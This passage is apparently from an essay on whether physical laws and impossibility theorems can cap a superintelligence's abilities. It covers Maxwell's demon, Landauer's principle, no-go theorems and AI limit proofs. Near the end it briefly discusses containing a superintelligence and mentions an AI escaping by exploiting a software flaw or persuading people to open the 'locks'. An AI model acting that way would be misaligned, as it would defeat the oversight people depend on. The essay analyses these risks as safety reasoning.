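where W is the number of those arrangements and k, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Entropy tends to rise because molecules that move at random are more likely to end up in a condition with many arrangements than in one with few.

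Four molecules can divide between the left and right halves of a box in 16 ways. Six of these put two molecules on each side, and only one puts all four on the left. Such a gas therefore gathers in the left half about one sixteenth of the time, and its entropy falls whenever it does. With more molecules, this soon becomes too rare to matter:

| Molecules in the box | Chance that all are on the left | Chance that at least 55% are on the left |
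|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 31% |
| 100 | about 1 in 10³⁰ | 18% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰ | about 1 in 10²³ |
| 2.5 × 10²² (a litre of air) | about 1 in 10^(7.5 × 10²¹) | about 1 in 10^(5 × 10¹⁹) |

The chance of finding the entropy below its maximum by an amount A is roughly e^(−A/k). Because k is so small, even a fall of a trillionth of a joule per kelvin has a chance of only about 1 in 10^(3 × 10¹⁰).

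In 1872 Boltzmann tried to prove from mechanics that the entropy of a gas must rise. Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876 that the laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse. If a gas has just spread from half of a box to the whole of it, reversing the velocity of every molecule would send the gas back into its half, and its entropy would fall. Boltzmann's proof excluded such cases by assuming that the velocities of molecules about to collide are unrelated. In the reversed gas they are closely related, because every molecule is on course to undo its earlier collisions.

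Reversed states of this kind are possible but extremely rare, so the derivation has to assume that real gases are not in one. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon*, argues that quantum theory can justify this assumption but classical mechanics cannot, because classical mechanics leaves no room for real randomness. Counting arrangements also suggests that entropy was probably higher in the past than it is now, so physicists usually assume as well that the universe began with very low entropy. Clausius needed neither assumption, because he was generalizing from observations.

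### A being that could sort molecules

Before Boltzmann's proof, James Clerk Maxwell saw that the second law might be only statistical. In a letter of 1867 he imagined two vessels of gas, A and B, separated by a wall with a small hole that a weightless slide can cover. Even at a single temperature, some molecules move much faster than others. A tiny being watches them and opens the slide when a slow molecule approaches from A or a fast one from B. The gas in A grows hotter and the gas in B colder, though the being has done no work. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, so a ship could after all draw its power from the heat of the sea.

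Physicists call this creature Maxwell's demon. Kastner quotes Maxwell's explanation of why people cannot do the same: "Only we can't, not being clever enough." On this view the second law describes a technological impossibility, which would limit people but not an agent with good enough eyesight and quick enough fingers. This is probably the first argument that an agent with enough intelligence and dexterity could violate a physical law.

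For decades the demon was only an illustration, but in the early 1900s physicists realised that they could see the effects of molecular motion under a microscope. Tiny grains in water jitter because molecules strike them unevenly, and a grain that jitters upwards has briefly turned heat into work. A machine that could accumulate this work would be a real version of Maxwell's demon.

Norton (2015), in *Maxwell's Demon Does Not Compute*, describes how Marian Smoluchowski examined several such machines in 1912. One was a trapdoor on a weak spring, which molecules could push open from only one side. The door has to be light enough for a single molecule to open, but a door that light also jitters with its own heat, so it keeps opening at random and letting molecules back through. Smoluchowski found a similar failure in every machine he considered, though he could not prove that every possible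 machine would fail. Norton adds that evolution has produced machinery as intricate as the ribosome but no cell that powers itself with heat from its surroundings, even though such a cell would have a great advantage. This is still a record of failures and not a proof, though it covers billions of years and a great variety of molecules.

After Smoluchowski's lecture, a listener named Kaufmann asked what would happen if an intelligent being operated the valve. Smoluchowski conceded that a being to whom physical phenomena were transparent could break the second law. But he added that intelligent activity might itself use up work, which might cancel the gain. Physicists spent much of the next century working out whether he was right.

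### Szilard's engine and the cost of erasing

In 1929 Leo Szilard, who later thought of the nuclear chain reaction, reduced the demon's task to a single molecule in a box. The box is in contact with surroundings at temperature T, and the engine runs in four steps:

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule on one side.
2. The demon finds out which side the molecule is on.
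3. The demon connects a weight to the partition, so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition into the empty half. Heat from the surroundings replaces the energy the molecule loses.
4. When the partition reaches the end of the box, the demon takes it out, and the molecule has the whole box again.

A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V. As its space grows from half the box to the whole box, it does work equal to

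∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. Heat from a single reservoir has turned wholly into work, and the demon can repeat the cycle as often as it likes. The second step is essential. A demon that guessed would connect the weight the wrong way round half the time, and the weight would then fall instead of rising.

Szilard concluded that finding out where the molecule is must create at least enough entropy to cancel the gain. His main reason was that the second law would otherwise fail. In 1950 Léon Brillouin supplied a physical mechanism. To see the molecule, the demon needs light that stands out against the glow of the warm surroundings, and producing this light takes more energy than the engine delivers.

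In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM, who was studying computers, argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, a claim now known as Landauer's principle. Erasing means resetting a memory to 0 whatever it held before. If the memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, it has two possible states and its entropy is k ln 2. After the reset it has one possible state and zero entropy. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, so at temperature T they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

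Charles Bennett applied Landauer's principle to the demon in 1982, and defended the result in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011). The demon's memory starts blank. Measuring the molecule changes the blank to "left" or "right", and exactly reversing the process would make it blank again. Bennett described mechanisms that could do this with as little dissipation as one likes, so the dissipation Brillouin found is specific to his method of measurement. Before the next cycle, however, the demon has to blank the memory whether it holds "left" or "right". This erasure dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy, which is the amount of work the engine gained.

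A demon with plenty of blank memory could postpone the work of erasing its records. In effect, blank memory is a fuel, though a very poor one. To gain a single joule at room temperature, the demon would have to fill about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, or about 44 million terabytes. Compressing the records would not save space on average, because whether the molecule is on the left or right is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and no method of compression shortens a random record on average.

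### Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

Earman and Norton (1999), in *Exorcist XIV*, pose a dilemma for explanations of the demon's failure that rely on information. The demon and the gas together either obey the second law or do not. If they do, the second law is enough to explain why the demon fails. If they do not, the claim that acquiring or erasing information produces entropy needs support from outside the second law, and Earman and Norton found none. Landauer's argument falls under the first case because it uses the second law to calculate the heat that erasure releases.

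They also described a demon that seems never to erase anything. Its memory has two states, "left" and "right", and starts each cycle in "left". If the demon finds the molecule on the left, it runs one routine and leaves its memory unchanged. If it finds the molecule on the right, it runs another routine, which ends by changing the memory from "right" back to "left". That change is reversible because the memory always holds "right" just before it.

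Bennett replied that both routines lead back to the same first instruction. When the demon reaches it, it has no record of which routine it came from, so the two paths have merged and the demon has erased a bit without an explicit command to do so. Bennett partly accepted the broader charge, agreeing that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. He still thought the principle useful because it corrects the common mistaken belief that every act of measuring or copying must dissipate energy. Jeffrey Bub defended the same view in *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*.

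This is a reasonable defence of Landauer's principle as a teaching aid. It would not persuade someone who suspects that a sufficiently intelligent agent could break the second law, because it assumes that the law holds.

Norton later found an argument that does not use the premise. Suppose the molecules of a gas have a million possible arrangements, and in only a thousand of them the fast and slow molecules are on separate sides. A successful demon has to bring the gas from almost any of the million arrangements into one of the thousand, and then return to its own starting state. But the laws of mechanics are reversible, so two different starting states can never lead to the same final state. The demon therefore cannot succeed, because nearly a million starting states would have to lead to only a thousand final states.

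Real positions and velocities vary continuously, so the exact proof compares volumes in phase space instead of counting. Each point in phase space specifies the position and momentum of every particle. According to Liouville's theorem, a set of states that evolves by Hamilton's equations, the standard equations of mechanics, may change its shape but never its volume. A working demon would have to squeeze a very large volume into a very small one. Norton gives a parallel proof for quantum mechanics, in which the number of independent states replaces volume.

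The proof does not depend on how the demon works, so it applies to a simple trapdoor as well as to an intelligent being. It assumes that the demon starts in the same state whatever the arrangement of the gas, works for nearly every arrangement, has no contact with anything else, and returns to its starting state. The proof does not rule out a demon whose memory may end in any of a thousand states, because a thousand memory states and a thousand gas states make a million combinations. Bennett's demon, whose memory fills as it works, is an example. The two accounts therefore agree about what the demon can do, although Norton thinks the language of information has done the subject more harm than good.

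The proof also assumes Hamilton's equations or their quantum counterpart. Earman and Norton discuss imaginary force fields that would sort molecules without any intelligence. These fields do not obey Hamilton's equations, and nobody has found one in nature. Almost every successful theory in physics has Hamiltonian form, so the evidence for this assumption comes from the study of planets, electric circuits and atoms as well as heat.

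Kastner reports that two philosophers, Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker, still consider the demon compatible with fundamental physics. She objects that they treat uncertainty about the molecules as ignorance that a better-informed being could remove, whereas quantum mechanics limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a velocity. Norton's proof is another reason to doubt that the demon is possible, because it holds even if the demon can make any measurement that mechanics permits.

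### Experiments on single particles

Boltzmann accepted that his theorem fails for bodies with very few molecules (Carberry, Reid and colleagues, 2004, *Fluctuations and Irreversibility*). In the 1990s, Denis Evans and his colleagues worked out how often it should fail. According to their fluctuation theorem, a process that creates an amount A of entropy is e^(A/k) times as likely as one that destroys the same amount, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The ratio is only about 2.7 when A is k, but about 22,000 when A is 10k and about 10⁴³ when A is 100k.

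In 2002 Genmiao Wang, Evans and others tested this at the Australian National University. They held a microscopic bead in water with a focused laser beam, moved the beam relative to the water, and calculated from the bead's path how much entropy each run had created or destroyed. Usually the beam had to do work to drag the bead along, but sometimes the water molecules happened to push the bead in the same direction, and the water's heat did some of the work. Foresight Institute's *Molecular machines might temporarily escape entropy* reports that over very short pulls the bead was almost as likely to take energy from the water as to give energy to it. Beyond about two seconds, nobody could have drawn useful energy from the water.

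Physics World's *Small systems defy second law* presented this as the first experimental deviation from the law. It did deviate from Clausius's version, but Boltzmann's had always allowed small, brief decreases in entropy. To exploit these decreases, someone would have to detect them as they happened and act on them, as Maxwell's demon does.

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, built a demon of this sort from a camera and a computer. They fixed a pair of joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface at one point, so that the pair could rotate as water molecules struck it. Electric fields made the rotation resemble a walk on a spiral staircase, with steps so low that a chance push could carry the beads up a step. Left alone, the beads gradually moved down.

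The computer checked the beads every 44 milliseconds. If a chance push had carried them far enough uphill, the computer shifted the electric field 1.1 milliseconds later, which blocked the way back down. The beads then climbed, gaining on average 0.062 kT more energy per check than the changing field gave them. Each check yielded about a third of a bit of information, which can be converted into at most 0.22 kT of energy, so the demon achieved 28 percent of the maximum. When the researchers made the computer react too late, the beads went down the stairs again.

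Toyabe and colleagues point out that the second law holds when the computer is included. If the computer drew 100 watts, it used over 10²² times as much energy in each cycle as the beads gained.

The heat released by erasing a bit is harder to measure, because 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules is far too little for a thermometer to detect. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes in full the first direct test, published in 2012. The memory was a glass bead in water, two thousandths of a millimetre across. A laser beam jumped between two positions 10,000 times a second, so the bead behaved as if it lay in one of two hollows with a ridge between them. The left hollow stood for 0 and the right for 1.

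To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser, which lowered the ridge, then moved the container so that the water dragged the bead towards the left, and raised the ridge again. They followed the same procedure wherever the bead had started, and used the drag on the bead and its recorded path to calculate the heat. They repeated each version a few hundred times.

Slower erasures released less heat. If the dragging lasted τ seconds, the average heat released was close to (0.69 + 8.15/τ) kT, or about 2.3 kT for five seconds and just under 1 kT for thirty. The best estimate for an infinitely slow erasure was 0.72 kT, compared with Landauer's limit of 0.693 kT. Some single runs released less than the limit, and a few even absorbed heat, so the limit applies only to the average.

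The bead sometimes ended in the wrong hollow, so the researchers had to estimate the heat of a perfect erasure from the successful runs. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem with a higher ridge, which the particle almost never crossed by accident. Their limiting value for the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. In a control, they lowered and raised the ridge in the same way but did not push the particle to either side. It ended up left or right at random, so nothing was erased, and the limiting value was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Almost all the work in the first experiment was therefore due to the erasure itself, not to moving the ridge.

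The figure of kT ln 2 also has a limited scope. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which erasing a bit took less work than this. The two hollows were unequal, and a particle gains entropy when it moves from a narrow hollow into a wider one, which reduces the work needed for erasure. Such a memory would not help a demon, because writing to the narrow hollow takes correspondingly more work.

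Both erasure experiments counted only the energy that went through the particle and left out the lasers, cameras and computers. Norton thinks this omission hides a larger increase in entropy, because any molecular-scale process must be driven to stop random motion from undoing it. Myrvold and Norton (2023), in *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"*, calculate that odds of 20 to 1 that a step is complete require an entropy increase of k ln 20, or about 3k. This is more than four times Landauer's figure, and it is required at every step. Wayne Myrvold had separately proved Landauer's principle from statistical physics, leaving out the equipment that drives the process, and he and Norton agree that their results are compatible. If Norton is right, a real demon would create even more entropy than Landauer's principle implies.

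### Quantum engines that exceed Carnot's figure

Once a demon has measured Szilard's molecule, the two are correlated, and the engine uses up this correlation when it does work. The small quantum engines that recently exceeded the Carnot efficiency also rely on correlations, but without a demon.

Aguilar and Lutz found that the efficiency η of such an engine obeys

η ≤ η_C + kT_c σ/Q

where η_C is Carnot's figure, T_c is the lower temperature and Q is the heat the engine takes in during a cycle. The quantity σ measures how strongly the engine and its reservoirs are correlated at the start of the cycle, and how far they are from equilibrium. When σ is zero, Carnot's formula returns.

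In their simulation, the correlations built up as each of the engine's two oscillators settled into equilibrium with its reservoir. Aguilar and Lutz suggest restoring these correlations, once the engine has used them up, by letting everything settle again in contact with outside reservoirs. But the outside reservoirs would then supply the energy, and the whole arrangement would be a larger engine running between them. If the outside reservoirs started out uncorrelated, Carnot's limit would apply to this larger engine.

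An experiment points to the same source for the extra work. *Correlation-boosted quantum engine* (2022) describes a device that exceeded the Carnot limit and consumed quantum correlations over its cycle. A review of related machines, *Thermodynamics of quantum systems under dynamical control* (2015), finds that some could yield more work than Szilard's engine. The energy stored in correlations accounts for the excess, and the second law holds once the measuring device is included in the calculation.

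None of these engines breaks the second law. Carnot's limit assumes that heat is the only input, but these engines also use correlations, which add very little. For an engine that takes in one joule of heat per cycle and gives off waste heat at 300 K, raising the efficiency by one percentage point would take at least 3.5 × 10¹⁸ bits of correlation per cycle. The University of Stuttgart suggests that quantum motors might one day power medical nanobots, which is a more plausible use than large-scale power generation.

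### The version that binds any agent

Clausius's statement that entropy never falls is too strong, since Wang and colleagues observed it falling. Carnot's formula fails for engines that begin with useful correlations. The version of the second law that holds in all these cases is about averages and counts everything, including the agent. Suppose an agent's surroundings are in equilibrium at a single temperature, the agent starts with no information about their detailed state, and its brain, memory and equipment end as they began. Then the agent cannot, on average, get any work out of those surroundings.

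An agent could still gain work by luck, but the chance of gaining an amount E this way is at most e^(−E/kT). Lifting a one-gram weight by one millimetre takes about 10⁻⁵ joules, and at room temperature the chance of gaining that much is less than 1 in 10^(10¹⁵). Even billions of attempts would make no practical difference to these odds.

Greater intelligence could also help an agent by showing it that its surroundings are not really in equilibrium. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* retells an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who imagined two kinds of argon that nobody can tell apart. Mixing them seems to change nothing until somebody discovers a new element, whifnium, that dissolves only one of them. A piston made with whifnium can then get work out of the mixing. With 40 grams of each kind at room temperature and equal pressure, it could yield up to about 3,500 joules, which the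 second law would have allowed all along. Planners can rely on the second law, but a superintelligence might find usable energy where they had seen none.

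## Formal proofs whose assumptions did not cover the case

If a formal proof is valid, its conclusion holds in every case that meets its assumptions, and no amount of intelligence will change that. A proof can therefore look like the best support for a capability cap. But it doesn't cover cases outside its assumptions, and people tend to remember the conclusion without them. As a result, several sound proofs gained a reputation for ruling out things that scientists and engineers later did.

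### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how likely each result of a measurement is. Some early quantum physicists, including Einstein, suspected the theory was incomplete. Particles might have further properties, known as hidden variables, that determine every result in advance, just as the unseen motions of molecules determine the pressure of a gas.

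In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out hidden variables. If they exist, it should be possible in principle to sort particles into groups whose members all have the same hidden values. Measuring any given quantity would then give the same result for every particle in a group. Von Neumann proved from four assumptions that no such group can exist. One assumption was that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average over any group of particles is the sum of their averages.

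Electron spin shows how the proof works. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives either +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics also treats the sum of the spins along two perpendicular directions, x and y, as a measurable quantity. Physicists measure it with a magnet pointing along the diagonal, and the result is either +√2 or −√2. In a group with no spread, the average of a quantity is the value that every member has, so the values themselves would have to add. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to −2, 0 or 2, not ±√2.

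In 1935 the German philosopher Grete Hermann objected to von Neumann's assumption that averages add. They add in every group that quantum mechanics describes. But measuring spin along x, along y and along the diagonal takes three different experiments, and nobody can do all three on one electron at once, so there is no reason to expect averages to add in the finer groups that hidden variables would define. Hermann argued that von Neumann could assume they do only by assuming that the finer groups have no distinguishing features, which was what he had set out to prove.

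In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. In his theory each particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, describes one of Bohm's examples, a high-energy particle in a closed box. According to Bohm, the particle is standing still. Measuring its momentum changes the wave, which sets the particle moving, so the experimenter finds one of the values that quantum mechanics predicts, not a momentum that the particle already had.

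Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, made Hermann's objection again without knowing of her work, and added a model that anyone can check by hand. Take electrons whose spin along x is always +1. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of 1 for the spin along x, 0 for the spin along y, and 1 for the sum. Bell gave each electron a hidden number between −½ and ½, with all values equally likely. For these electrons, his rule gives the following results:

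| Hidden number | Share of electrons | Spin along x | Spin along y | Sum, measured on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 to −0.35 | 15% | +1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| −0.35 to 0 | 35% | +1 | −1 | +1.41 |
| 0 to 0.50 | 50% | +1 | +1 | +1.41 |

The two spins do not add up to the measured sum in any row. But over all the electrons, the average spins add up to the average sum, and all three averages match quantum mechanics. Bell later told a magazine that von Neumann's proof was "foolish".

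Bub and Dieks (2018) defend von Neumann in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*. They argue that he excluded only theories in which the hidden properties have the same mathematical form that quantum mechanics gives to measurable quantities, and that he never claimed to exclude every kind of hidden variable. Bohm's theory is not of this kind, because in it the momentum an experimenter measures is not a property the particle had beforehand. Bub and Dieks also read the assumption about averages as merely defining the sum of two quantities that nobody can measure together.

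Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of von Neumann's four assumptions already defines such sums, so the claim that averages add is a further assumption and can be false. This seems right, but the theorem does not rule out Bohm's theory on either reading, so the disagreement makes little difference to the question of whether hidden variables are possible.

Historians disagree about how many physicists the proof misled. *Grete Hermann* (2008) links the neglect of Hermann's paper to a long-held belief that hidden variables were impossible. Dieks finds that leading physicists of the 1950s understood what von Neumann had proved. Acuña, in *Must Hidden Variables Theories Be Contextual?*, takes no side but thinks the theorem at least discouraged interest in such theories.

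Bell also derived an improved theorem from work by the mathematician Andrew Gleason. It requires averages to add only for quantities that an experimenter can measure together, and it still excludes hidden variables for all but the simplest systems. Bell found a weak point in this theorem too, the unstated assumption that a measurement's result does not depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. The danger, he wrote, was "not in the explicit but in the implicit assumptions". Planners who want to rely on a no-go theorem could check its proof for conditions that it uses but does not list.

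### Levitation, microscopes and molecules

In 1842 the English mathematician Samuel Earnshaw proved a theorem which implies that fixed electric charges cannot hold another charge in place. To stay where it is, a charge must sit at a point where its potential energy V rises in every direction. In empty space, though, V obeys

∂²V/∂x² + ∂²V/∂y² + ∂²V/∂z² = 0

Each term measures how V curves along one axis. If V curves upwards along two of the axes, it must curve downwards along the third, and the charge escapes that way. A similar argument covers permanent magnets, and adding gravity does not help because gravity obeys the same equation.

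The theorem assumes that the charges or magnets holding an object up do not change, and that the object keeps the same magnetism and does not spin. Engineers have made objects float by dropping each of these conditions. Some magnetic trains float because sensors constantly adjust the current in their electromagnets. In a toy called the Levitron, a magnet hovers above a base while it spins fast enough. Water and graphite become weakly magnetic in opposition to any field around them, which pushes them towards where the field is weakest, and that can be in mid-air. In 1997 physicists in the Netherlands used this effect to float a live frog. The theorem still holds when its conditions are met, so nobody can make one fridge magnet hover, without spinning, over a fixed arrangement of others.

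Ernst Abbe, a German physicist who designed microscopes, found in 1873 that a lens cannot separate two points closer together than about

d = λ / 2A

where λ is the wavelength of the light and A, the numerical aperture, depends on how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light of 500 nanometres and a very good lens with A = 1.4, the limit is about 180 nanometres. A ribosome is roughly 25 nanometres across, so biologists supposed that light microscopes would never show them details on that scale.

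Abbe's limit arises because a lens turns each point of light into a blurred spot, and the spots of neighbouring points merge. The merging hides detail only if neighbouring points shine at the same time. In 1994 Stefan Hell proposed surrounding the spot with a ring-shaped second beam that stops fluorescent molecules from glowing, so only those in the ring's dark centre still shine. This improves the resolution from Abbe's limit, d, to about d/√(1 + I/I_s), where I is the intensity of the second beam and I_s is a constant that depends on the dye. If I is 99 times I_s, the microscope resolves details ten times finer.

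In 2006, Eric Betzig and his colleagues instead switched on a few scattered molecules at a time, so that the spots did not overlap, and calculated the centre of each spot. With N particles of light from a molecule, the error in locating it is about √N times smaller than the spot, so 400 particles give a twentyfold improvement. Repeating this thousands of times builds up a picture. In both methods the lens still obeys Abbe's formula. Hell and Betzig shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with William Moerner, who had been the first to detect single molecules with light.

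Biochemists were similarly surprised by the speed of some reactions. Two molecules cannot react until they meet, and in 1917 Smoluchowski calculated how often random motion brings them together. The rate is proportional to 4πDR, where D measures how fast the molecules wander and R is how close they must come to react. According to Asimov Press, this gives between 100 million and a billion encounters a second in a solution of one mole per litre. In the early 1970s, however, some proteins seemed to find their target sequences on DNA faster than this.

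Smoluchowski had assumed that the molecules search in three dimensions. But a protein can land anywhere on the DNA and slide along it, searching in one dimension and occasionally hopping to another stretch. Researchers watched a fluorescent protein do this in 2007. Sliding may not explain the whole excess, because the early experiments used water with little salt, in which electrical attraction also draws the protein to the DNA.

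Cells also seem to beat a limit on accuracy. When a cell builds a protein, it has to choose the right building block from among similar ones. At equilibrium, its error rate depends only on how much more tightly the right one binds. The physicist John Hopfield calculated in the 1970s that cells were about a thousand times more accurate than this limit allows. He proposed that they use energy to check each choice again. If a single check lets through one mistake in 100, two independent checks let through one in 10,000. The limit applied only to a system that uses no energy for checking.

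In each case, people got past the limit by changing a condition that had seemed too obvious to question. A superintelligence would be well placed to look for such conditions. The second law of thermodynamics is harder to get around, because the version that includes the agent and all its equipment leaves very few conditions to change.

### Theorems about learning machines

Researchers have several times proved limits on machines that learn, and these limits have often been avoided by a small change in design. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such machines in their book *Perceptrons* (1969).

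The best-known limit concerns a machine that should answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. The inputs have weights a and b, and the machine answers "yes" when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t is at least 0. With one input on, the answer must be "yes", so a and b each exceed t. Then a + b exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the machine wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on, whatever the weights.

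A network with a second layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit fires if at least one input is on, another fires if both are, and a third fires if the first does and the second does not. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more, but they wrote that they expected the extension to be "sterile". They had not proved this, and it turned out to be wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised an efficient way to train networks with several layers, and modern AI grew out of such networks.

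Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, pass their input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that in a single pass a transformer can solve only problems that a certain kind of shallow circuit can also solve. Suppose someone repeatedly shuffles five cups and asks for their final order. If a conjecture about shallow circuits is right, no transformer can answer this in one pass for every length of shuffle.

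The theorem does not cover a transformer that writes down intermediate steps. If the model notes the order of the cups after each shuffle, it can work out each new order from the previous one and the latest shuffle. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that, with enough written steps, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Language models now routinely write out intermediate steps before they answer. Once developers let them do this, the single-pass theorem was no longer a cap on what they could solve.

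David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, imply that no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible problems, which seems to undermine the idea of general intelligence. Suppose a learner has seen ten cases and must predict "yes" or "no" for three more. If all eight possible sets of answers are equally likely, the learner will get 1.5 right on average, whether it uses a brilliant method or flips a coin.

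*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) points out that the no-free-lunch theorems depend on the assumption that every possible problem is equally likely. That assumption does not hold in the real world. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules for sorting objects into two classes, and programs of up to 1,000 bits can express fewer than 2^1,001 of them. Almost all the rules are therefore patternless lists of answers, which nobody has any reason to learn. The problems people care about have structure that a good learner can exploit. The theorems also apply to human brains, so they give no reason to expect AI to stop at the human level.

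In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues published a theorem about human-level AI. They imagined an engineer who can use any learning method and collect as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She must find a program that behaves like a person noticeably more often than it would by chance. They proved that any method that reliably did this in a reasonable time would also solve problems that, according to a standard conjecture, no fast program can solve. They concluded that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows far too fast to be practical.

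The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof allows the link between situations and behaviour to be almost anything, including a pattern constructed to be hard to learn. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and nobody has shown that it is one of the hard ones. To repair the proof, van Rooij and her colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely. They would also have to account for every learning system favouring some patterns over others, since the favoured patterns may happen to suit human behaviour.

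Guerzhoy's objection means that the theorem does not establish a limit on AI, though it does not show that human behaviour is easy to learn. Even without the objection, the theorem gave only a conditional bound.

### Undecidability

Computer scientists call a question about programs undecidable if no single program can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, is whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a checker always got this right. A programmer could then write a program that feeds its own code to the checker, runs for ever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no perfect checker exists.

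In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what a program computes. If some programs compute a function with a certain property and others do not, no checker can correctly classify every program.

These theorems show that every checker fails on some program, but not that there is any particular program on which every checker fails. A program that adds two numbers and prints the answer, for example, obviously stops. Mathematicians have constructed programs whose behaviour the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle, but engineers can avoid writing such programs. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. This was possible largely because they had designed the code to be easy to verify.

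Undecidability also limits AI systems. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no machine, however intelligent, will compute anything that Turing's idealised computer could not. So a superintelligence cannot have a checker that works perfectly on every program either. Planners can rely on this limit, but it blocks very few harmful plans, because an AI trying to break into a computer only needs to find one flaw in that computer's software.

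### A catalogue of impossibility results, and one entry tested

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists more than 40 impossibility results that bear on AI. It sorts them by the mechanism that causes the trouble:

| Mechanism | Source of the impossibility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A finite set of rules has to settle infinitely many cases | Undecidability |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Working out a system's inner state from its outputs |
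| Induction | Many explanations fit the same limited experience | No free lunch |
| Trade-offs | Several goals conflict | Arrow's theorem on voting |
| Intractability | An answer exists but takes too much time or memory to find | Building up some ethical rules from individual cases |

Brcic and Yampolskiy attribute all five to a mismatch in size between what somebody has and what they want to cover. They also distinguish results about formal systems from results about systems that learn from data, and record whether each result has a proof. Several do not, including Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. They list the uncontrollability of AI as proved, but only "under degenerate conditions".

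The entry for "uncontainability", the claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence, has no such qualification. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published an argument for this claim in 2021. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first and then harms people. The second program causes harm only if the first one stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program is harmful could therefore always tell whether a program stops, which is impossible.

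The argument shows that no checker can give the right answer for every program. But people who want to contain an AI only have to deal with one or a few systems, and they can choose which ones to build. They can also accept false alarms. A checker that rejects every program without a proof of safety will reject many harmless programs but will never let a harmful one through, provided the proofs establish safety. Locks, power switches and network barriers do not depend on predicting what a program will do. The theorem covers none of these methods, so "uncontainability" is a misleading name for it.

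Fox also objects that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether people can decide if an arbitrary machine is contained, moral or intelligent, so such questions are not necessarily undecidable. He adds that a proof may well be possible for particular systems and traits.

Containing a superintelligence could still be hard, since it might find a flaw in the locks or persuade someone to open them. The entry provides very little evidence either way. Like many others in the survey, it also concerns what defenders can do, whereas a capability cap has to limit the AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that some of the theorems are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. They conclude from the deductive results that nobody can have a 100 percent guarantee of security, which is a more modest claim than the names of the entries suggest.

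### Errors in the proofs themselves

The proofs discussed so far in this section were valid, but people applied them too widely. A proof can also contain a mistake, in which case it fails to establish even its stated conclusion.

The classification of finite simple groups shows how often this happens in a long proof. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. It is an impossibility claim because it rules out any others. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians, and probably nobody has checked all of it by hand.

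Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Dozens of AI agents under human direction wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. They found many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record.

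The most serious error was in the proof of the unbalanced group theorem, one of the main components of the classification of finite simple groups. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depends. Mathematicians had relied on the theorem for 40 years despite this faulty proof. The theorem itself is true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin et al.) reports a proof by another route.

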